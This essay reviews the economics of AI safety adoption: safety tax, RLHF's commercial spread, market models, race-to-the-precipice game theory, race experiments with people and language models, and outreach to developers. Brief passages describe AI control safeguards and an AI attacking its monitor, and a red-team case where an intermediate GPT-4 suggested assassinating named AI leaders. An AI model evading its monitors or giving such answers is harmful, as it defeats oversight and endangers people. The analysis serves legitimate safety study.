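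Safety training can make a model worse at other work. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines this "safety tax" as the drop in a model's reasoning performance from before safety training to after it. A model that solves 80% of a set of problems before the training and 76% afterwards has a safety tax of four percentage points. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several studies that found such losses in models that reason step by step before answering. Training a model to reason better can also make it less safe.

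How much capability a model loses in safety training depends heavily on the method. Some researchers got a better trade-off by using shorter chains of reasoning in the training, and others by freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning while they trained the rest. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evidence on AI evaluation, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that more of one means less of the other. The survey also discusses a less welcome explanation for small losses: some safety training may change very little in the model, affecting when it refuses far more than what it knows. The evidence for this comes from particular models and does not show that all safety training is so shallow.

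Engineering work belongs in *C* too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts a technique's complexity as part of its tax, along with any loss of ability, and argues that developers are more likely to use techniques that are simple and reduce ability little. The paper's method adds synthetic documents to the text a model first learns from. It requires no new algorithm, and the researchers found only a marginal effect on the model's general abilities.

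### How training on human feedback spread

Developers adopted one safety technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), without pressure because its *B* was so large. In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs and choose the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then reward the main model for outputs that the second model rates highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues published an influential early version in 2017, in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. They wanted a way to give an AI a goal that nobody could write down as a formula, which is close to the problem the Singularity Institute had hoped to solve with theory.

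The method's commercial value became obvious when OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, its large language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. Applying the method to the full-sized model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. The new models scored somewhat lower on standard language tests, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text back in. OpenAI made these models the default in its paid service in January 2022, and released ChatGPT, trained by a similar method, that November. Other leading developers soon used human feedback in their own chatbots.

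RLHF is the best historical evidence against a sweeping version of Dai's prediction. A company with no interest in human survival would still have adopted it, because customers will pay for a model that does what they ask. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) point out in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that RLHF makes models both better at summarising text and more likely to decline harmful requests.

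But a developer can train a model to be helpful without training it to be harmless. OpenAI gave GPT-4 one round of human feedback to make it as helpful as possible and another to make it harmless. A tester using the version between the two rounds posed as an anti-AI radical who wanted to slow the technology down, and the model suggested assassinating leaders of the field and named them. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI meant to release that version, but it shows that a developer who stops once the product is pleasant to use has adopted RLHF and still lacks protection against harmful answers. RLHF spread on commercial merit, but it makes models do what their trainers reward, and each developer chooses what to reward.

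### Safety that buyers can see

Perhaps the second round will also become profitable once people rely on AI for more important work. A bank that lets an AI move money will pay for one that doesn't steal. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak partly agrees, especially about AI agents that act on their own, but he expects markets to adapt too slowly. He compares AI with commercial aviation, which now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. Airlines and passengers had strong reasons to want safe planes, yet the death rate per kilometre travelled took fifty years to fall a hundredfold. Barak doubts that AI developers will have fifty years. They also have no single measure of success comparable to a safe landing, because a general AI can go wrong in as many ways as people can.

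The aviation comparison may even overstate how well the market encourages safety, since a crash is public and its victims include the airline's customers. With AI, buyers can easily tell whether a model writes better code, but they would struggle to tell whether it has become less likely to help a terrorist. Guest and colleagues add that a developer may keep most of the profit from a system while strangers bear most of the risk. Customers who want reliable software have no particular reason to pay to protect strangers either. Market pressure therefore encourages the safety that buyers notice and care about, and does much less to protect people who never bought the product.

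A technique can even leave the public worse off by making a dangerous product just safe enough to sell. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley". To see how it works, keep the accident from the earlier example, which costs the developer $100 million and everyone else $10 billion, and suppose that releasing a product would earn $5 million:

- Without the technique, the chance of an accident is 10%. The developer's expected loss is $10 million, so it does not release the product.
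- With the technique, which happens to be free, the chance is 4%. The expected loss is $4 million, so the developer releases the product and expects to come out $1 million ahead. Everyone else now faces an expected loss of $400 million.

The technique worked as its makers promised. If the developer had given full weight to other people's losses, it would have withheld the product at 4% too.

### A model of safety spending for profit

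Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, worked out how much safety companies would buy if they cared only about profit. The model has one upstream developer that provides a language model and at least two downstream firms that build competing products on it. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Decisions come in a fixed order:

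1. The upstream developer decides how much safety data to train its model on.
2. Each firm bargains with it separately over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much further safety training to pay for.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and the market sets prices.

A firm's cost per unit sold is *a* + *b* ÷ *N*^β. Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* measures how much imperfect training costs the firm, *N* is the effective amount of safety data, and β describes how quickly accidents fall as data grows. A firm's own data suits its product better than the upstream developer's, so *n* upstream examples are equivalent to only *n*^ρ of the firm's own, with ρ between 0 and 1. If ρ were 0.5, ten thousand upstream examples would be equivalent to a hundred of the firm's own.

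All these companies are indifferent developers, with a *v* of zero, but many of them still pay for safety because accidents cost the firms money and a safer model lets the upstream developer charge them more. When the upstream developer spends more, firms may cut their own spending, but the total does not fall. However, the returns diminish. Suppose β is 1 and the firms are paying for some of the training themselves. If regulators double what each accident costs a firm, the formula implies that the firm will use about 41% more safety data and that accidents will fall by only about 29%.

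Tsoy found that downstream firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from the others. But tougher competition can reduce total safety spending by leaving every firm with less profit to protect. The upstream developer may spend too little, since its work benefits every customer but it keeps only part of the gain. The firms would be willing to pay jointly for a safer model, but they don't end up doing so when each bargains separately.

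The model assumes that additional safety data never makes the AI less useful, that no firm gains so much from AI that it drives the others out of the market, and that accidents decline smoothly as training increases. The last assumption is reasonable for rude or mistaken answers, which are common enough for firms to count, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The main results also leave out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. Tsoy's work gives a good reason to expect indifferent companies to deal with embarrassing chatbots, but no reason to expect them to prevent an extinction, since they would never have to pay for it.

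### Safety budgets

Developers seldom decide about one technique at a time. A company might be willing to give up at most 5% of its computing power for safety. That limit would rule out Anthropic's 2025 filters, while the 2026 version would leave four percentage points for other techniques. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* examines when it works to think in terms of such a limit. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy. In its model, people who want more safety can invent techniques that give more protection for the same loss of usefulness, or they can get the developer to accept a larger loss.

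The model fits a careful developer in a hurry quite well, such as one with a reckless competitor a year behind. It can also fit a developer who cares much less, if someone inside the company has leverage. Employees who threaten to quit may win changes up to some total cost, and they will choose the changes they think do the most good within that limit. Even an indifferent company has reason to listen, because good engineers are expensive to replace.

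It works badly when the pressure comes from people with different ideas about safety. A company that wants to calm its critics will look for the cheapest way to do so, which may do little about the danger. Redwood Research warns that the effort can then go into safety theatre, a form of nominal adoption. Cost still matters in these cases, but it may matter more whether outsiders can understand a demand and check that the company has met it. The essay therefore favours techniques that still work when a company installs them without much conviction. Its example is AI control, safeguards meant to work even if the AI tries to get around them. Outsiders can test these more easily than they can test an AI's motives. One commenter doubted that cheap control techniques will last, since an AI that is good at hacking can also attack the monitor.

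### Safety research that helps the careless

Safety techniques spread most easily when they make products better, which worries the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch. He argues that advances in safety and alignment almost always bring powerful AI closer, because companies quickly use them to ship products and build tools for their own engineers. An AI that reliably does what its user intends will help a careless user write the code for an unsafe successor. Methods for seeing inside a model help developers improve it, whatever they want it for. If Critch is right, careless developers will adopt much of safety research, but only the parts that make their systems more useful.

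Guest and colleagues describe how safety techniques can make AI more capable by raising revenue. In their example, human feedback made GPT-4 more useful, so customers were more willing to pay for it and OpenAI had more to spend on its successors. Safety research can also lead to more capable AI by accident. One group of researchers said that work on the inner mechanisms of models had inspired a design that could handle longer texts. Guest and colleagues suspect that such accidents matter less than the revenue, because so many people are already trying to make AI more capable.

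Critch wants researchers to think about who will use their results, not to stop working. He allows that faster progress could sometimes be safer, for example if a delay let computing power build up that a later AI could use all at once. One reader replied that work on obedience is worth doing, even if it speeds up AI progress, as long as people are more likely to die because nobody can give an AI the right goal than because an AI obeys the wrong person. Another thought that staying out of the field would be little comfort if powerful AI arrived anyway and nobody had a good plan for aligning it. Redwood Research adds that careful developers who make faster progress can devote more resources to safety, though fewer than one might hope, because advances leak to other companies through products, new hires and hacking.

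In 2013 Dai argued for secrecy on similar grounds, because a published result also reaches developers who will use the parts that speed up their work and ignore those that protect other people. The Singularity Institute was already deciding case by case what to publish. It discussed low-risk questions openly and might share some results only with researchers it trusted. A critic of the institute thought this was self-defeating. He argued that the institute would almost certainly not build the first general AI, so it could do the most good by publishing as much as possible for the people who might. He also thought it had little chance of getting a design right without outside scrutiny.

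Secrecy makes more sense for a team that expects to finish a Friendly AI before anyone else than for the makers of safety plugins, since developers can't install a plugin they don't know about. Guest and colleagues suggest a compromise in which researchers whose findings could also speed up AI share them only with people building safeguards. They concede that this would often be the wrong choice, because it stops other scientists from checking the work.

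Their other proposal is that governments and charities should pay for research that reduces large risks much more than it makes AI useful, since companies already have good reason to fund research that makes AI useful. A careless developer would gain little from stealing such risk-reducing research or from using it, so someone else would have to give the developer a reason to adopt it.

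## How competition changes the decision

The calculations so far left out rivals, and rivals can lead even a developer who cares about everybody's safety to skip a technique. Suppose a careful laboratory is racing one competitor to build a very powerful AI, and only the first system to arrive matters. The laboratory puts the chance that its own system causes a disaster at 10%, or 5% with a certain safety technique. It puts the chance for the competitor's system at 30%. The technique takes time to apply, so using it lowers the laboratory's chance of finishing first from 60% to 40%. The overall chance of disaster is then:

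- without the technique: 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%;
- with the technique: 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%.

The laboratory skips the technique in order to protect people. It would use the technique only if it would still have at least a 48% chance of finishing first.

This reasoning depends heavily on the 30% figure. The competitor may likewise believe that the laboratory is the more dangerous of the two, and then both skip the technique, although they can't both be right.

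Company leaders have described their own position similarly. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

### The race to the precipice

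Much of the later work on this problem builds on a model published nine months after Wei Dai made his objection. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first AI. (The letters below are separate from those in the earlier formulas.)

1. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
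2. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first.
3. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
4. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works.

The "enmity" *e* measures how bad a rival's safe victory is for a team. At 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

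Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below *s* − *D*. It compares two payoffs:

- If it overtakes, its AI works with a probability just under *s* − *D*, so it gets about *s* − *D*.
- If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, so it gets *s*(1 − *e*).

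The follower overtakes when *s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The highest *s* the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore *D*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the top team in a race of any size, with *D* as its lead over the second-place team.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of *s* = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader can choose *s* = 0.5, and the chance falls to 50%. The leader values safety in both cases, since a disaster leaves it with nothing, but it accepts the risk because the follower would otherwise win with even less safety.

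These figures hold only if complete safety reduces capability by one full unit. If it reduces capability by *k* units instead, the same steps give *s* = *D*/(*ke*). With *k* = 0.2, the leader who faced an 80% chance of disaster could adopt complete safety. A lower alignment tax can therefore make a close race much safer. Armstrong and colleagues do not vary the alignment tax, but they get the same effect by making skill matter more relative to risk-taking, which lowers the danger in every version of their model.

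### A team that would win at any price

Every team in the 2013 model has the same values, but Dai's objection concerns developers whose values differ. We can see how such a developer would affect the race by adding a reckless team that gets a payoff of 1 from winning, whether or not disaster follows. Safety can only reduce this team's chance of winning, so the team always chooses a safety level of *s* = 0.

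A careful leader with a reckless team behind it gets nothing if it loses, because the reckless team's AI is certain to cause a disaster. The leader therefore has to win, and it can spend no more than its whole lead on safety, so *s* = *D*. Its enmity no longer affects the result, since there is no chance of a safe victory by the rival. For a lead of 0.2, the chances of disaster are:

| Who is ahead | Who is behind | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.4 |
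|---|---|---|---|
| Careful team | Careful team | 80% | 50% |
| Careful team | Reckless team | 80% | 80% |
| Reckless team | Careful team | 100% | 100% |

When enmity is 0.4, a reckless team raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80% even though it loses the race. When enmity is 1, a reckless team that is behind makes no difference, because a careful team in its place in that race would also give up all its safety to catch up. The effect is larger when averaged over many races. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, replacing one of two careful teams with a reckless one raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83% when enmity is 1, and from 35% to 83% when enmity is 0.4.

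A reckless team that is more than one unit behind has no effect, because the leader can be completely safe and still win. Reducing how far safety sets a team back also helps the careful leader here. If complete safety sets a team back only a fifth as far, a lead of 0.2 is again enough for it. No such reduction is large enough to help if the reckless team is ahead.

### More teams and more information

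Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more information usually make the race more dangerous. The table applies their formulas to careful teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
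| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Low safety hurts a team only if it wins, so a team that expects to win one race in five has less reason to be careful than one that expects to win half the time. Information about where teams stand does harm because those that learn they are weak, or only just ahead, gain most from reducing safety. Without this information, teams all choose the same moderate level of safety.

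More teams can make the race safer when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. The chance falls because only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

Taken literally, the result on information is an argument for secrecy between laboratories. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, which teams need to agree on more safety than the race would otherwise allow.

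### When racing stops

Teams in the 2013 model choose once and can't respond to one another. In more recent models, a developer can see that a rival has slowed down and react, and in some of them racing stops without anyone forcing it to.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance until each decides to stop for good. Advancing raises a firm's profits but risks a disaster that ends all profits. A firm that has stopped keeps earning from what it has built. If its rival stands still, a firm gains by continuing only while the percentage growth in its profits exceeds the risk of disaster. For example, it would stop if another month raised profits by 2% but carried a 3% chance of disaster. The paper proves that neither firm goes past this point if each can immediately see that the other has stopped, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too. These firms care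 only about profit, so the result applies to indifferent developers.

It breaks down when the firms distrust each other. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that news of a stop takes time to arrive and that each firm thinks its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops:

- If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. A firm that stopped alone would lose profits and probably prevent nothing.
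- If trust is middling, the firms may stop at once or race until disaster, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

The first outcome can occur even if no crazy firm exists, because it is enough for developers to suspect that one does. A few developers of the kind Dai described could therefore do harm just by making careful developers doubt one another.

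*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same economists, models firms that can slow down and speed up again. In the model, safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the most advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. Firms race if the danger is low and keep pace with safety knowledge if it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can sustain itself. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, but even very fast research does not rule out a race.

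In the newer model, hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm can build up a secret lead before its rival responds. Seeing what a rival does lets a firm answer restraint with restraint. The 2013 result about information was the opposite, because in that model knowing a rival's capability only helps a team decide how much safety to give up. Transparency therefore helps if companies can respond to each other in time, but may otherwise do harm.

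*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two countries that can either race towards superintelligence, at an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. Both pause out of self-interest if losing control would be bad enough for them compared with the value of winning. They are most likely to race when they are nearly level. In one case, the leading country pauses but the other races because it sees a small chance to overtake. The trailing country holds out because of its position and might have paused if it had been ahead. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe, but the argument can be judged on its assumptions.

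In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) concludes the opposite, that making the catastrophe worse does not deter anybody. In a simplified version of the argument, there is a 50% chance of catastrophe whoever deploys a powerful AI first. A developer who deploys has a 50% chance of the prize, while one who waits as its rival deploys has no chance of the prize and faces the same risk of catastrophe. Because that risk is the same either way, only the prize affects the decision. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which developers deploy despite an expected loss, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

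The cancellation requires that waiting does nothing to reduce the danger. If waiting lowered the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 49%, a developer would wait whenever the harm to it from a catastrophe was more than fifty times the value of the prize. Tan argues that more hopeful models describe the decision before a race begins, and that once the race is under way, a developer should assume its rival will keep accelerating. But firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can still stop or slow down partway through. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether rivals would respond to restraint, which the mathematics can't settle.

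### A race for a prize with shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) estimates how much competition could speed up AI development. In the model, laboratories advance from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory spends 5% of its computing power on safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers. Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up, and a catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the gains of all of them. But a laboratory that reaches the more advanced AI earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

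| Situation | Computing spent on capability | Length of the transition | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, but speed does not help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three laboratories under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two laboratories race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

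The common rule is the single pace that would be most profitable for the laboratories jointly, ignoring losses to the public. Under that rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the accumulated danger by 0.25 percentage points, on a scale where the dangers of successive months add up. A racing laboratory needs a cut of about 8.3 points to justify the same delay. Of these, 0.25 make up for receiving its profits later, and another 0.5 are needed because its delay reduces only its own third of the industry's danger. The remaining 7.5 make up for its lower chance of winning the prize.

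Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability. He then worked out how much an early arrival must improve a laboratory's chances for it to choose that speed. So the model does not show that companies race this hard, only how strong the competition would have to be if they did. With a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule still lowers it to about 4%, but the prize is less important. It accounts for 44% of the difference between racing and the common rule, compared with 65% in the main case. (These are averages, because the answer depends on whether one removes the prize or the shared danger first.)

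Gan finds that racing laboratories go faster when safety improves, which cancels part of the improvement. If safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% at the old speed, but only to 66% once the laboratories sped up. Gan also finds that if every laboratory raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would still be 54% in a race, compared with 4% under a common rule. A safety technique can therefore spread to every developer and still give less protection than its tests suggest.

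The other result is that one careful laboratory achieves little by itself. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals reduce the share of computing power they use for capabilities only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is about 27% of what the rule would achieve if it applied to everyone.

Gan also considers an ideal form of open source in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, and they all slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Real releases are late and incomplete, and they also reach foreign competitors, which the model does not include.

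### People and language models in a race

All these models assume that developers calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, watched people play a race instead. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. Each participant represented a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round, under these rules:

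- Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half.
- Both players earned 1 point for a round if both chose Safe, and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.
- From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round.
- The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.
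- A winner could suffer a setback and lose all the points from the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

| Maximum risk | Expected points each if both always choose Safe | Expected points each if both always choose Unsafe | How often participants chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
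| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Participants chose Unsafe 58% of the time after the first round. They did so about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. At either level, two players who always chose Unsafe would do far worse than two who never did. But a player who always chose Safe against a rival who always chose Unsafe would expect only about 5 points, so someone who expects the rival to choose Unsafe can do better by choosing it too. A separate test of participants' appetite for risk did not predict how they played.

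The rival's previous move was the best predictor of a player's next choice. For a player who had just chosen Safe and would otherwise have had an even chance of choosing Unsafe next, the researchers estimated that chance at about 65% if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048). It was not significant in a version that ignored players' first moves. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being further behind slightly lowered the estimated chance of choosing Unsafe again.

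In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the rate of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Similar averages can come from very different behaviour. Claude Opus 5 averaged 33%, but it chose Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

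The models responded differently to being behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When prompted to act as a risk-loving executive, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. The researchers suspect this reversal arose because choosing Unsafe had put those players in the lead. Position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano's choices.

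A model can also make a legal move without being able to work out its effect. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. It was not one of the seven, so this result may not apply to them.

### From games to companies

The participants in the human experiment played for a few pounds, could not talk to each other, and risked only their own earnings. Their choices are therefore weak evidence of how much people care when their decisions endanger strangers. Pham and colleagues point out that the game also leaves out regulation, collective harm and uncertainty about what real systems can do.

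A different weakness of the mathematical models is that nobody has measured their most important quantities. Researchers can't observe a company's enmity towards a rival or its trust in one, and the chance of catastrophe is a matter of judgement. So the models are more useful for finding out which facts matter than for predicting the risk. Most of them also treat a company as a single decision-maker.

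How much speed a company gives up for safety depends on the technique. Training on human feedback or adding Anthropic's newer filters would hardly slow a company down, but it could lose its lead by holding back a finished model for six months. The race models are best suited to decisions about delaying a release.

Real companies resemble these models in one respect, because some developers' promises to pause now depend on what competitors do, much as participants in the experiment responded to their rivals' last moves. An indifferent company could also use this condition as an excuse not to pause.

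## Persuading developers

Outreach to developers, through conversation or writing, tries to get them to take safety more seriously by changing what they believe. It can raise their estimate of the danger, tell them about techniques they hadn't heard of, or make carelessness embarrassing among colleagues. It much less often changes how much they care about strangers.

Suppose a developer believes that the filter from the earlier example, which costs $2 million a year, lowers the chance of an accident by only 0.1 percentage points. If the developer values a stranger's dollar at one cent, the filter is worth $0.7 million to it, and it refuses. If somebody convinces it that the real figure is 1 percentage point, the value rises to $2.5 million and it installs the filter. For an indifferent developer, the same change in belief raises the value from $0.6 million to $1.5 million, which is still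 too little. That developer would need another reason to install the filter, such as a reputation for safety that saved it $600,000 a year in recruiting.

### The 2013 exchange on outreach

In the thread under his post with Sotala, Joshua Fox said he understood the Singularity Institute's position to be that promoting safety to other AI projects was useless, because their designers would have to scrap what they had built and start again with safety first, and practically nobody would do that. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, disagreed. He granted that people find it hard to understand something when their salary depends on not understanding it, but he thought better arguments, more technical progress and a clearer danger could win developers over. He also thought it was too early to spend much on this, because he doubted that outreach would yet work on even 10% of the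 most intelligent AI researchers, and he thought the people then working on general AI were probably not the ones who would eventually build it.

The pessimistic view rests on Yudkowsky's belief that plugins cannot work. If they can, a developer who changes its mind does not have to scrap anything. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt said that the more technical work safety researchers do, the later in a project a developer can add the result, while a method that developers must build in from the start needs less research but much more outreach. Yudkowsky, who was in the same conversation, had little hope of handing results to a random AI project that was about to destroy the world. But developers can add most of the safety techniques in use today late in a project, so they need less persuading than Fox's summary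 implied.

### What happens when researchers hear the arguments

Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers in February and March 2022, choosing 92 from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates first argued that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, as when a company tells an AI chief executive to maximise profit without exploiting anyone. Gates then argued that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off. At some point in the conversation, 55 researchers accepted the first argument. Gates asked 58 people whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 said yes, though Gates tended not to ask those who seemed unmoved.

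Five to six months later, 82 of the researchers replied to a follow-up message. Of these, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it led them to do something new at work. Nobody in that 15% had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview.

Short readings had much less effect. In a survey of AI experts, Field (2025) gave each participant one of four texts at random. Three were warnings by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention catastrophic risk. Participants rated nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the warnings had about as little effect as the magazine article. Only 87 people continued past the reading, roughly 22 for each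 text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

Field found a link between unfamiliarity with safety ideas and a lack of worry, but it is weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether experts think people overstate catastrophic risks (the square of the −0.23 correlation). Teaching every sceptic the vocabulary might therefore change few minds.

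People who are new to the arguments seem easier to persuade. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after Nate Soares spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. The 89 people who answered both surveys estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similar loss of human power.

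| How familiar they were with the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderately | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Ten experts are too few to show much, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Attendees also answered the second survey right after the talk, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. But the pattern is discouraging for anyone hoping to persuade the heads of AI companies, who heard these arguments long ago. A likely reason, given in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, is that people with established careers have more settled views of the world, which take a much longer dialogue to change.

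Arkose, a nonprofit, offered such conversations on a larger scale. Between December 2023 and June 2025, it held one-to-one calls with 311 machine-learning professionals, lasting 37 minutes on average. Of the 52% who gave feedback straight afterwards, 78% (about 41% of everyone Arkose spoke to) said the call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. But only 2.3% of the researchers Arkose invited responded, and it closed for lack of funding.

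The low response rate points to a problem with all this evidence, which comes from people who agreed to an interview, answered a survey, attended a lecture or booked a call. A developer who does not care about AI risk would probably have ignored the invitation. None of the studies measured whether a participant's employer adopted a safety technique. They show that conversation can change the minds of willing listeners, and that a few of them then act.

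### Changing the industry

Even a thousand persuaded researchers might not change what their companies do. Ruthenis (2022), in *Reshaping the AI Industry*, argued that safety advocates should therefore try to change the field's incentives and habits, and treat individual converts as a means to that end. Ruthenis gave three reasons:

- If a safety technique adds 10% to the computing a model needs, developers who will not take trouble over safety now may not use it.
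- Ruthenis estimated that the field does 49 hours of other research for every hour on safety. If every researcher gave another 2% of their time to safety, the total would roughly double.
- Every hour or dollar that moves into safety is one that no longer speeds up the race.

Ruthenis separated persuasion, which gives people new beliefs, from framing, which changes the weight they give to beliefs they already have. Persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, and a failed attempt makes the next one harder. Specialists respond better to framing, so Ruthenis suggested offering AI researchers things they already want, such as good pay, a less crowded field and problems with measurable results.

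John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, commented that machine-learning researchers greatly underrated "prosaic" alignment, meaning methods for making systems like today's safer without a new theory of intelligence. He thought this was a mistake even for researchers who ignored extinction and wanted only useful, interesting work. His four explanations were poor marketing, a lack of benchmarks and datasets, the need for human participants in experiments, and the amount of computing required. Publicity solves only the marketing problem, while money and shared tools could solve the rest. An anonymous commenter added that doctoral students need to finish a paper within a year or so, and that AI safety offered few projects they could complete in that time.

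Another commenter, Koen Holtman, warned against trying to frighten people into changing careers. He thought advocates should instead seek agreement that long-term risks need more work, which even researchers who reject predictions of an apocalypse may accept. The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected, much as Wei Dai had, that even if the whole industry came to take safety seriously, computing would keep getting cheaper and somebody would eventually build an unsafe AI in a basement. Winning over the industry would give people more time to solve the technical problem, but they would still have to solve it. Ruthenis agreed.

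### What AI leaders were asking for by late 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reports that Amodei argued companies should slow down because their models' abilities are advancing faster than safeguards and governance. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. Elon Musk also responded favourably.

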